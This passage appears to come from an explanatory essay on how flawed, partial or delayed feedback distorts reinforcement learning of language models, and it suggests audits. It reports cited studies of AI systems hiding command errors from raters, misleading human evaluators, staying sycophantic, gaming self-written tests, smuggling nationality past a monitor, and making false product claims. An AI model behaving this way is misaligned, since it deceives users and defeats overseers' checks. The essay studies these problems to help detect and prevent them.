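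*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) found that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and statements with added expressions of certainty only 0.82. Statements with added hedges scored below zero, according to the summary in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025). The highest-scoring policy would therefore state everything plainly, without expressing certainty or doubt.

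Zhou and colleagues traced the bias to the human preference data. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones, and the researchers found no matching preference for expressions of certainty. The gap is small, and people may have rejected some of the hedged answers for other faults.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, isolated the effect of hedging by keeping the answer the same and only adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They tested five reward models, four of them among the best available. All five significantly preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with the hedge, although a good reward model would score the hedged version higher. Hedging the correct answer also reduced the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average.

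Even a small penalty for hedging can remove hedging completely. Suppose a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and takes off 0.1 for a hedge. A policy that is right with probability p earns p on average if it answers plainly and p − 0.1 if it hedges. The plain answer earns more at every p, so training favors dropping the hedge whether an answer is 10% or 90% likely to be right. Users then can't tell from the wording whether an answer is a guess.

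General language models used as judges may have a similar bias. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had three models peer-review edited texts. Adding hedges to confident versions lowered the scores from all three, and so did adding emphatic words to hedged versions. As with the reward models, the consistent effect was a penalty for hedging rather than a bonus for emphasis.

Correcting one bias can make another worse. Developers sometimes penalize long answers because reward models have tended to favor them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that a length penalty also removes hedges, because they add words. The paper didn't test that explanation directly, and it used only one dataset, reward model and policy, but developers can easily check for the problem by counting hedges before and after training.

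### When bad rewards seem to work

A well-known result appears to contradict much of this. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. A random reward passes right and wrong answers equally often, so a + b is exactly 1 and the formula predicts no systematic improvement.

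Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards, and even the Qwen model's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition. Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations.

- Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a limit on how much one update can change the probability of the policy's output. They argue that it amplifies habits the model already has, in this case a useful one of reasoning in the style of computer code.
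- Others suspect that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
- A third group argues that the effect of clipping is too small to matter and that the strength of the model is what counts, since some models outside the Qwen family also improved.

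The question is still open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The evidence of contamination seems hard to dismiss for MATH-500 in particular, and contamination would also explain why the gains faded on a newer test. But it can't easily explain the gains in other model families unless those models had seen the questions too.

Training on wrong answers can also look less harmful than it is. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that replaced the answer key with the model's own wrong answers. Of these, 16.4% turned out to be right, because the original key was incomplete or the checker had marked an equivalent answer wrong. When all the answers really were wrong, training on them lowered the MATH-500 score by 9 points.

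A higher benchmark score after training is weak evidence that the grader was sound. A better test is to repeat the run with random rewards, preferably on models from more than one family, and measure the results on questions written after the models' training data was collected. If random rewards raise scores nearly as much, the improvement probably didn't come from the grader.

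## Checking for outcomes that are only partly observed

Even an evaluator that makes no mistakes can score only the outcomes it sees. Some outcomes are missing because the learner never took the actions that would have produced them. Others are missing because the evaluator saw only part of what the learner did. An auditor should check for these problems separately, because trying more actions can fix the first but not the second. For example, an evaluator that can't see error messages will miss them however many actions the learner tries.

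### Outcomes of actions not taken

Suppose a manager hires 20 of 100 applicants, and 14 of the 20 (70%) do well. If 56 of the 80 rejected applicants (also 70%) would have done well, the manager did no better than random selection. The manager will probably feel like a good judge of people anyway, and the firm can't check this from its records because the rejected applicants went to work somewhere else.

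Einhorn and Hogarth (1978) used tasks like this to explain why people have so much confidence in judgments that are often poor. Their formal model combined how well a person's judgment predicts the outcome (its validity) with features of the task that also affect results. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981), their later review, lists three such features: the base rate, the selection ratio (the share of applicants the firm hires) and the effects of being hired. The model showed that people could learn and maintain overconfidence in poor judgment under a wide range of conditions.

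These features can add up. Suppose 70% of all applicants would do well, and the manager's judgment is only slightly informative, so 80% of the top-rated tenth would. If a firm hires only that tenth, and its training program helps half of the people who would have failed succeed, its success rate is 90%, of which the manager's judgment contributed ten points.

An ordinary calibration check could miss the problem. A manager who gave each of the 20 hires a 70% chance of success would be perfectly calibrated for those hires, but might have given each rejected applicant 30% when the right number was also 70%. To find that mistake, the firm would have to hire some people it meant to reject. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (2024) applies this approach to lending, where a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. It adds exploration strategies that collect outcomes for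 groups the classifier would otherwise turn down.

When an RL policy settles on one approach, its rewards no longer show how well the alternatives would have done. For example, a coding agent might always start editing immediately and succeed 70% of the time, when asking the user a question first would have raised this to 90%. If all eight attempts in a GRPO group start editing immediately, their rewards contain no information about the benefit of asking.

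### How people fill in missing feedback

When people don't see the outcome of a decision, they may fill it in themselves. *Constructivist Coding* (Elwin et al., 2007) tested how people learn when they get feedback on only some of their decisions. Contrary to a common worry, the missing feedback didn't impair their performance. But they had reconstructed part of what they learned from their general knowledge of the task, rather than only recording the outcomes they had seen.

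In *Effect of Conditional Feedback on Learning*, Ghaffarzadegan describes how this reconstruction can go wrong. The participants underestimated how common positive cases were, and Elwin and colleagues argued that this was because the participants assumed their rejections were correct. Ghaffarzadegan simulated a judge who makes that assumption. The judge scores each case and accepts it if the score is above a threshold. Half the cases are good, with scores that average 1, and half are bad, with scores that average 0. Both groups have a standard deviation of 1, so the best threshold is 0.5, halfway between the averages.

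After each mistake, the judge moves the threshold toward the score of the misjudged case. Accepting a bad case raises it, and rejecting a good case lowers it. With feedback on every case, a judge who started at −2 found the best threshold. With feedback only on accepted cases, a judge who assumed that all rejections were right never lowered the threshold, which drifted above 0.5. A judge who assumed that all rejections were wrong would accept too many cases.

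The goal of a task can also affect whether people correct false beliefs. *Living and Learning* (2012) reports two experiments in which participants played a recruitment officer and began with incorrect beliefs about the applicants. When their goal was to perform well, they hired fewer people than when it was to learn, and they kept these beliefs because the people they hired seemed to confirm them. The participants who hired fewer also came to think that suitable applicants were rare. When the goal was to learn, participants corrected their beliefs.

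Developers have to decide how to reward actions whose outcomes nobody observes, because a policy update doesn't infer the missing outcomes. Suppose a support agent can either answer a customer or pass the case to a person. Developers who always give 0 for a handover are treating every handover as worthless, even when the agent would have given bad advice, while those who always give 1 are treating every handover as necessary. Either choice affects training much as the judge's assumption affects the threshold. An auditor should therefore check what reward the environment gives when nobody observed the result, and what assumption lies behind it.

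### Underestimates from stopping early

Selective feedback can cause overconfidence, but it can also make a learner underrate a good option. In the hot stove effect, for example, a bad first experience makes people avoid something permanently.

Suppose an option gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its true value is 0. A learner tries it once, tries it again only if the first reward is +1, and then estimates the option's value as the average of the rewards it received.

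| First try | Second try | Probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | none | 1/2 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| +1 | +1 | 1/4 | +1 |

The average estimate is −0.5 + 0 + 0.25 = −0.25. Every payment was fair and the learner did the arithmetic correctly, but there was a second test only after a lucky start.

*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) showed that learning by repeating successes creates a bias against options that at first look worse than they are. The bias is strongest against risky and unfamiliar options. Slower or less precise learning reduces it, but also makes a learner more likely to persist with bad options.

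A learner's estimate of an option can be biased even if the learner doesn't give up on it entirely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) considers a learner who samples an option with a true value of 0 twice, then ten more times if the first average was positive but only once more if it was negative. After a first average of +1, the ten new samples lower the expected final average to 1/6. After a first average of −1, the one new sample raises it only to −2/3. If payoffs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the expected final average is −0.141, and about 59% of learners end up with an average below zero.

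Denrell proves that the bias reverses if bad early results lead to more sampling. In the example with payments of +1 and −1, trying again only after a loss gives an average estimate of +0.25. Developers could easily introduce this bias by accident, for instance by rerunning an evaluation when the first score disappoints them and averaging the two. Either bias fades as the total number of samples grows.

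Better statistical methods help only partly. Denrell shows that when learners use Bayes' rule, and so give less weight to small samples, their estimates are correct when averaged across all learners. But if they sample more after good outcomes, most of them still end up with estimates that are too low, offset by a minority whose estimates are too high.

The bias probably matters most for approaches that a policy has to practice. If an agent's first few attempts at writing its own tests fail, it may never write them often enough to get good at it. Large groups make this less likely because one unlucky attempt counts for less, but they can't help once an approach is so rare that no group contains it.

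### Overestimates from picking the best

Choosing the option with the highest estimate causes the opposite error. Suppose two options are both worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher one is 1/√π, or about 0.56, on average, because the learner tends to pick whichever option the noise has raised. The error grows with the number of options, and the highest of ten such estimates is about 1.54 on average. This is called *maximization bias*, and according to *Self-correcting Q-Learning* (2020), researchers have also studied it in economics, decision analysis and auctions.

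It is a well-known problem in Q-learning, a family of RL algorithms older than today's language models. Q-learning keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each action it moves the estimate toward

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward the action earned, s′ is the state it led to, and γ, usually a little below 1, discounts later rewards. The maximum covers all actions a′ available in the new state. Taking the maximum favors estimates that happen to be too high, and the update passes the excess back to the previous state. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) explains that the error then spreads to the states that lead to that one.

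Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, separated choosing an action from estimating its value. The algorithm keeps two sets of estimates, uses one to pick the best action and takes that action's value from the other. If their errors are independent, luck in the first set doesn't inflate the second. But this *double estimator* can underestimate, because the first set sometimes picks the wrong action. With the same noise as before, the averages are:

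| True values of the two options | True maximum | Larger of two estimates | Double estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | +0.56 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | +1.20 | +0.76 |

In the second row, noise makes the worse option look better about 24% of the time. The double estimator therefore gets a value of 1 in 76% of cases and 0 in the rest.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) found that DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, substantially overestimated action values in some Atari games. The paper showed that estimation errors of any kind can cause overestimation, and it adapted the double estimator to neural networks to create Double DQN. According to *Deep Double Q-learning*, Double DQN removes only part of the bias. This is probably because its second network is an older copy of the first, so the two tend to make similar errors. Removing the bias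 completely may not be the right aim, since *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) found in its experiments that replacing overestimates with underestimates isn't always an improvement.

GRPO doesn't take a maximum over estimated action values, so language models trained with it don't get maximization bias in this form, but the people who train them can introduce a similar bias when they pick the version with the highest test score. Suppose a team saves ten versions of a model that are all equally good, with a true score of 60%, and tests each on a benchmark where the random error has a standard deviation of two points. The highest score will be about 63%. As in Double Q-learning, the team can correct for this by choosing a version on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

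### When the evaluator sees only part of the work

In every example so far, the learner at least got accurate feedback on what it did. But a rater may see only the final message of an agent that ran fifty commands, and a program may check only the finished file, not how the agent produced it.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) analyzes what RLHF does in this situation. In one example, an agent runs commands to install a graphics driver and other software while a person reads the log. If a step fails, the log shows an error message. But the agent can add "2> /dev/null" to a command to discard its error messages. The person then sees an empty log and can't tell whether the agent hid an error or never attempted the step.

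In this analysis, evaluators form beliefs about what happened that must be consistent with what they saw. Standard RLHF assumes that evaluators compare the true values of two attempts. Here, they compare the values they expect given their beliefs, so RLHF trains the policy to maximize the value evaluators believe it achieved.

This can favor hiding errors, as in a made-up example where an installation works 60% of the time. Success is worth +1, a visible failure −1, and not trying 0. A hidden failure is worth −2, because the user goes on to build on software that isn't installed. When the log is empty, the person thinks there is a probability h that it hides an error and 1 − h that the agent didn't try.

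- An agent that leaves errors visible has a true value of 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. The person sees everything, so the believed value is also 0.2.
- An agent that hides errors has a true value of 0.6 − 0.8, or −0.2. Its believed value is 0.6 − 0.8h.

Hiding errors looks better whenever h is below 0.5. If the user suspects a hidden error only 10% of the time, the believed value is 0.52, more than twice that of the honest agent. Yet the user would have been better off if the agent hadn't tried.

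Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. They also describe *overjustification*, where a policy sacrifices real value to make its good work more visible. Suppose a quiet installation always works and is worth 1. The user sees no output, thinks there is only a 50% chance it worked, and so values it at 0.5. A version that prints pages of confirmation is worth only 0.9 because the user has to read them, but the user then knows it worked and values it at 0.9. RLHF would teach the agent to print the pages.

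Their main theorem concerns policies that are best by the evaluator's beliefs but not in reality. For any policy, write V for its average true value, O for the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates its attempts, and U for the average amount by which the evaluator underestimates them. Then

believed value = V + O − U

Suppose training prefers some policy to the one that is truly best. The preferred policy has a higher believed value but a lower true value V, so its O − U must be larger, which requires a higher O, a lower U, or both. A higher O together with a higher believed value is deceptive inflation, and a lower U together with a lower true value is overjustification. So whenever RLHF goes wrong in this setting, at least one of the two occurs.

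A policy can be "deceptive" in the theorem's sense without intending to mislead or having any idea of what the person believes. It only has to hide errors now and then and get higher ratings when it does. The theorem doesn't establish how large the loss will be or whether training will find the policy it describes.

Whether hiding errors keeps earning reward depends largely on whether the evaluator updates their beliefs as the policy changes. In the installation example, an agent that always attempts the step and always hides errors leaves an empty log only after a failure, so an experienced rater should raise h toward 1, and hiding errors would no longer increase the agent's reward. This correction can't happen if developers collected the ratings earlier and trained a fixed reward model on them. It is also unlikely if raters never find out which empty logs concealed an error, like the manager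 who never hears about rejected applicants.

An auditor can estimate the problem directly by having someone regrade a random sample of attempts with access to the whole session, including commands, discarded output and changed files, and comparing these scores with the ordinary ones. The average difference is O − U. Estimating the two parts separately is useful because large overestimates and large underestimates could cancel out. The auditor should also repeat the exercise late in training, because a policy that rarely hid errors at the start may do so routinely by the end.

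### Raters who approve more wrong answers

RLHF can also train a model to exploit limits on what raters manage to check, even when nothing is hidden from them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's work was correct. The model answered questions about long passages in one task and wrote programs in the other. RLHF made the model better at convincing people that its work was correct, but did not make the work more accurate. The rate at which people approved wrong work rose by 24.1% on the passage questions and 18.3% on the programs.

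The researchers also trained models with a perfect check on correctness in place of the imperfect reward. They rewarded question-answering models only for correct answers, and coding models only for programs that passed every test in the benchmark. Correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the passage questions, the reward did not depend on the explanations, which were generally unconvincing, so people often chose "unsure" about correct answers.

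This comparison makes it harder to attribute the result to RL in general, since the same kind of training improved correctness when the reward depended on it. But the exact check was also selective. It covered only the answer, not the explanation people needed to judge whether to believe it. A team that replaces its raters with an answer checker may therefore get a more accurate model that its users have trouble trusting for the right reasons.

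Three to ten minutes is also not much time to check a program or an answer about a long passage. Raters with more time would presumably catch more errors, so the size of the effect probably depends a good deal on how long they have. But commercial raters often have tight time limits too, and model outputs have become longer and harder to check.

### How a wrong belief can confirm itself

In the recruitment experiments, people's choices produced evidence that seemed to support their mistaken beliefs. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies an economic theory of this process to language models. In this account, a model acts on its beliefs about what earns reward, its actions determine what evidence it gets, and it then adopts whichever belief best fits that evidence. If every belief it can hold is false, the best-fitting one can keep leading it to take a bad action.

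The main example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Suppose agreeing with a mistaken user is rewarded with probability p, and correcting the user is rewarded with probability q. The model estimates p and q on the false assumption that they add up to 1, as if users who like agreement must dislike correction by the same amount. If it always agrees and is rewarded 60% of the time, it estimates q at 40%. It therefore keeps agreeing, even if q is really 80%.

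The next table works this out for four pairs of probabilities.

| p (agree) | q (correct) | After always agreeing, the model expects correcting to earn | After always correcting, it expects agreeing to earn | Long-run behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7, so it switches | 0.2, so it stays | Correcting |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4, so it stays | 0.2, so it stays | Either one can last |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7, so it switches | 0.6, so it switches | Back and forth |
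| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4, so it stays | 0.6, so it switches | Agreeing |

Correcting the user earns more in the first three rows, but it is the only stable outcome in just the first row. For a learner with this false assumption, honesty is the only stable outcome when q is above 0.5 and p is below 0.5. A learner without the assumption would need only q to be higher than p. If every pair of probabilities were equally likely, the assumption would cut the share of pairs where honesty is the only stable outcome from a half to a quarter.

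In the second row, where p is 0.6 and q is 0.8, the model's belief favors agreeing if it has agreed more than 75% of the time so far, and favors correcting if it has agreed less often. Two copies of the same model could therefore develop opposite habits in the same environment because they behaved differently at the start.

Xu and colleagues tested the theory on models from six families, including Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and small versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4o. In each 50-step run, a model saw its ten most recent results and responded to users who had their facts wrong. It received rewards with preset probabilities, which the researchers varied over a ten-by-ten grid. The models' behavior largely matched the theory. They were almost always honest when only honesty was likely to be rewarded, and almost always sycophantic when only sycophancy was. When both were likely to be rewarded, they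 often got stuck in sycophancy, and when neither was, they switched back and forth.

However, a model could produce a similar pattern by following a much simpler rule: repeat an action that was just rewarded, and switch after a failure. Such a model would also keep choosing the same action when both actions are often rewarded, and alternate when both are rarely rewarded. The results are therefore weak evidence that the models held the particular false belief described in the theory.

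In another experiment, a model could act honestly for a guaranteed 10 points or deceive, gaining 100 if it succeeded and losing 100 if caught. Deception has the higher expected payoff only if the chance of being caught is below 45%. The system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) restricted each model's beliefs about this risk to a set range, while the real risk varied from 0 to 100%. Models restricted to roughly 0 to 10% deceived nearly every time, even when the real risk was close to 100%, while those restricted to 90 to 100% almost never deceived, even when it was zero. Models with a range of 10 to 60% fell in between and deceived less as the real risk rose, though they often still deceived when it was above 45%.

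A lack of feedback can also protect good behavior, as the pessimistic models show, because a model that never deceives doesn't discover that it could get away with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should shape a model's beliefs as well as its rewards. But a model that keeps deceiving after its instructions describe the risk as tiny may just be following those instructions, so the experiment can't show that beliefs acquired in training would be as hard to change.

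These models also learned from results in their prompts, without any change to their weights. An RL update, by contrast, doesn't depend on a theory of how the reward for agreeing relates to the reward for correcting. If a GRPO group contains both kinds of answer, and agreement is rewarded 60% of the time and correction 80%, the corrections get higher advantages on average and training favors them. But if a policy already agrees with users 99.9% of the time, even a group of 64 answers would include a correction only about 6% of the time, so the policy could stay sycophantic for a long time.

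## Checking for feedback that arrives late

Feedback can be accurate and complete but come too late to be of much use. A coding agent may make a bad design choice at the start of a session and fail a test hours later. Its developers see the real outcome, but they can't easily tell which of several hundred actions caused it, which is known as the *credit assignment* problem. Financial advice may take years to turn out well or badly. Developers training an AI financial adviser can't wait that long, so they reward something they can measure sooner, such as the client's satisfaction.

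### Many actions, one outcome

Many RL methods, including Q-learning, discount later rewards by a factor γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, of its value. An action that yields 1 immediately is then worth more than one that yields 100 after 500 steps. With γ = 0.999, the later reward would keep about 61% of its value and be worth far more than the immediate one.

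Basic GRPO avoids this problem because it gives the first action as much credit as the last, but it gives irrelevant actions the same credit too. Suppose an early choice raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%. Even after 200 attempts with each choice, the expected 10-point difference is only about twice its standard error. Meanwhile, training reinforces useless actions that happened to appear in successful attempts. Like random grading errors, these accidents should average out, so they mostly slow learning. But averaging them out requires many attempts, and long sessions take a lot of compute to repeat.

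Several methods from 2026 try to divide the credit more finely. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* works backward from the outcome to estimate the value of each step. *GraphHCA* simplifies this to a ratio, the chance of success after an action divided by the chance before it. An action that raises the chance from 40% to 60% gets 1.5, and one that lowers it from 40% to 20% gets 0.5. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* mixes credit for the whole attempt, which is coarse, with credit for single steps, which is noisy. It had the highest average success rates among the methods compared on simulated household and shopping tasks.

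In *Self-Credit* (2026), the policy summarizes its session and cites the turns that mattered most. The algorithm compares the cited actions in successful and failed attempts, then gives some of them extra weight. This beat the strongest competing methods on search and research tasks. Although the policy helps assign its own credit, the reward still comes from the final outcome, so citing a turn shouldn't make a failed attempt count as a success.

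Better credit assignment doesn't correct a bad reward. If an agent passed by deleting a test at step 300, a method that is good at finding the decisive step will more quickly teach it to delete tests.

### Ordering too much beer

People can also learn the wrong lesson from accurate but late feedback. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987; journal version 1989) analyzes 11 sessions of the Beer Distribution Game. Each team has a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. The first three order beer from the next player in the chain, and the factory brews it. Beer takes at least three weeks to arrive. Each week, a player pays $0.50 for every case in stock and $1 for every case they owe but can't deliver. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week for the rest of the game.

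The teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings. Customer demand never went above eight cases, but the factories' orders peaked at an average of 32.

Sterman explained most of the variation in orders with a rule of this form:

order = expected demand + α(target − stock − β × beer on order)

Here α is the share of a shortage that the player tries to fix each week, and β is the share of the beer already on order that the player takes into account. The average β was only 0.34. One factory player had an α of 0.65 and a β of 0. Facing a steady shortage, this player would order 65% of the missing beer in each of the three weeks before the first delivery came, or 195% of what was needed. With a β of 1, the orders would have been about 65%, 23% and 8%, or 96% in total.

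After the game, most players blamed the customers for the swings. When Sterman asked them to sketch customer demand, most drew it rising and then falling, and some didn't believe the real figures. *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* (Croson and Donohue, 2006) found that the swings persisted even when everyone knew the distribution of demand.

If an agent playing Sterman's beer game earned more reward for lower total costs, training would favor accounting for beer that had been ordered but not delivered. But if developers scored each order after two weeks, before the beer arrived, the score would miss the cost of ordering too much. Sterman didn't measure the players' confidence, so the game is better evidence of misread feedback than of overconfidence. His results also don't show how much practice would have helped the players.

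### When an early signal replaces the outcome

Suppose an assistant can give two kinds of advice. Advice A immediately pleases 90% of users but works for only 40%, while advice B immediately pleases 70% and works for 70%. If the reward is 1 when a user is pleased and 0 otherwise, A averages 0.9 and B averages 0.7, so training favors A. Collecting more of these ratings only makes A's lead more certain.

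Adding a little late feedback may not help either. If a share w of the reward comes from the real outcome and the rest from the immediate rating, A earns 0.9 − 0.5w and B earns 0.7 whatever w is. B earns more than A only if the outcome makes up more than 40% of the reward.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of substitution with a shopping chatbot. The chatbot sees a table of features and prices for three products, but the shopper has to ask about them. Each shopper has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Buying nothing gives a utility of 0, and buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement gives −1. Buying a suitable product gives a utility equal to the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

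A larger language model simulated the shoppers and chose one conversation from each pair. In ordinary RLHF, it chose before it was given the outcome of the purchase. In *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS), it was first told whether the product met the requirement. Two hundred people also shopped with chatbots trained in these two ways.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
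|---|---|---|
| Simulated shoppers: satisfaction (−1 to 1) | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Simulated shoppers: true utility | −0.71 | +0.18 |
| People: satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People: satisfaction afterward (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| People: true utility | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| People: regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The simulated results are for Llama-2-7B and the human results are for Llama-3-8B. A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated shoppers bought something unsuitable, since no other outcome has negative utility. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. People's first ratings of the two chatbots were nearly the same, so a developer who relied on those ratings would have missed the problem.

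Hindsight helps because the chatbot can change what a shopper expects from a product but not the product itself. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims, so exaggerating no longer increases its reward. This may be why a rough simulator was good enough. When the researchers used the small assistant's own model to simulate outcomes, true utility still reached 0.12.

However, the missing fact was already in the table when the shopper gave the first rating. The experiment is therefore partly about raters misled by what they can't see, and a fact-checker could have caught the false claims without waiting. Investment advice would be a harder test, because the simulator would have to predict events that nobody can look up.

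### The GPT-4o update

A similar problem seems to have affected ChatGPT in spring 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

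OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and didn't separate the effects of the changes, so we can't tell from this case how much the ratings alone contributed.

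The tests before release had much the same weakness as the new reward. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, preferences between answers and use of the model, and the results were good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because users seemed to like the update.

OpenAI planned to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily instead. This should help discourage advice that people later regret, but it would still reward flattery that they keep enjoying.

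### The danger of rewarding distant results

Rewarding the final outcome avoids relying on a misleading early signal, but it can also teach a policy to take early steps whose only use is to set up a later exploit. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* to prevent this.

Ordinary RL gives an action credit for the rewards that follow from it later. MONA gives it credit only for

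r = r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's approval, based on how useful the action looks for the rest of the task. The overseer judges the action without seeing what it led to. The policy can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary RL in three environments.

- In a simple grid world, an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. Each box earns 1 and each step costs 0.01. By blocking the camera with a box, the agent can push in both boxes and get paid twice. Ignoring any discount, this is worth doing if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Under MONA, blocking the camera gets no credit for the second payment, and the agent didn't learn to do it.
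- In a programming task, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests and then code that had to pass them. The reward for the tests covered whether they were valid and correct but not whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary RL taught the model to write correct but very easy tests, followed by bad code that passed them. The MONA model earned less reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.
- In a loan task, the model summarized an application without mentioning nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that the right decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. Ordinary RL taught the model to smuggle nationality into the tone of its summaries, so the same finances sounded worse for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality missed this.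 The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

A policy trained with MONA won't learn a good strategy if the overseer can't see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. It looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA also can't prevent exploits that take only one step, such as telling users what they want to hear. The researchers didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025 and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

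MONA and RLHS seem to give opposite advice about showing outcomes to evaluators. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of the loan task where approval depended on the decision that a separate, fixed copy of the model made from the summary. The policy learned to influence that copy, and the hidden signals returned. In the shopping task, nothing the chatbot said could change a television's resolution. Late outcomes therefore seem safest as a reward when the policy can't tamper with them. When the policy can tamper with them, an overseer's approval is safer, but the result then depends on how well the overseer predicts what will work. An overseer who wrongly expected advice A to work better than advice B would train the policy to give advice A.

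### Forecasts that resolve later

A model that forecasts news events usually can't affect them, so forecasting is a good test of late but truthful feedback. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 100,000 questions, some from the prediction market Polymarket and the rest generated automatically. The model saw news headlines from before each forecast and gave a probability. Its reward was the negative squared difference between that probability and the result, coded as 1 or 0.

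On 1,265 later questions, the expected calibration error was 0.089 for the original model, 0.062 for the average of seven forecasts from the trained model, and 0.043 for market prices. The algorithm mattered, since ordinary GRPO pushed many forecasts toward 0 or 100%.

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger improvement from training Qwen3-32B with a related score on events that resolved days to weeks after the forecast. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's calibration error fell from 0.2175 to 0.1042. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model didn't improve calibration, so the gain probably came from the training. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* found that training on questions made from daily news improved calibration and reduced false answers on a test of factual knowledge.

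These three projects trained on events that had already happened and hid the later information from the model, so they didn't have to wait for answers. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that does wait. At 8 p.m. each day, a model searches the web and forecasts events due to resolve the next day. The system stores these attempts, looks up the results 24.5 hours later, fills in the rewards and updates the model. All three models the team trained became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds.

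These results make it hard to blame overconfidence on delay alone. But a one-day delay is short, and each attempt ends in a single probability, so credit assignment is much easier than in a session with hundreds of actions. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) also warns that rewarding a forecast on one outcome can encourage reasoning that merely rationalizes that outcome. *FutureWorld* leaves out questions whose answers it can't find in time, so its feedback is somewhat selective as well as late.

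With longer waits, the policy may also change so much before the reward arrives that the stored attempts no longer resemble what it does. Training on a day-old forecast is probably fine, but advice that a model gave three years ago may be of little use for training the current one.

### Testing the early signal on old cases

Delay alone mainly slows learning, leaves the model training on outdated attempts and, where the algorithm discounts heavily, leads it to neglect distant effects. Whether the model learns to flatter users or advise them honestly depends instead on what developers reward while they wait for the real outcomes. An auditor should therefore check whether that early reward ranks actions in the same order as the outcomes do.

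Developers can run this check without delaying training if they have older cases whose outcomes they now know. With 50 past users who got advice A and 50 who got advice B, the expected difference in how often the advice worked is 30 percentage points, about three times its standard error, so even this small sample would probably reveal that the immediate ratings favor the wrong advice. The cases should include users who stopped using the product, since they may be the ones for whom the advice failed. As with regrading whole sessions, the auditor should repeat the check late in training.

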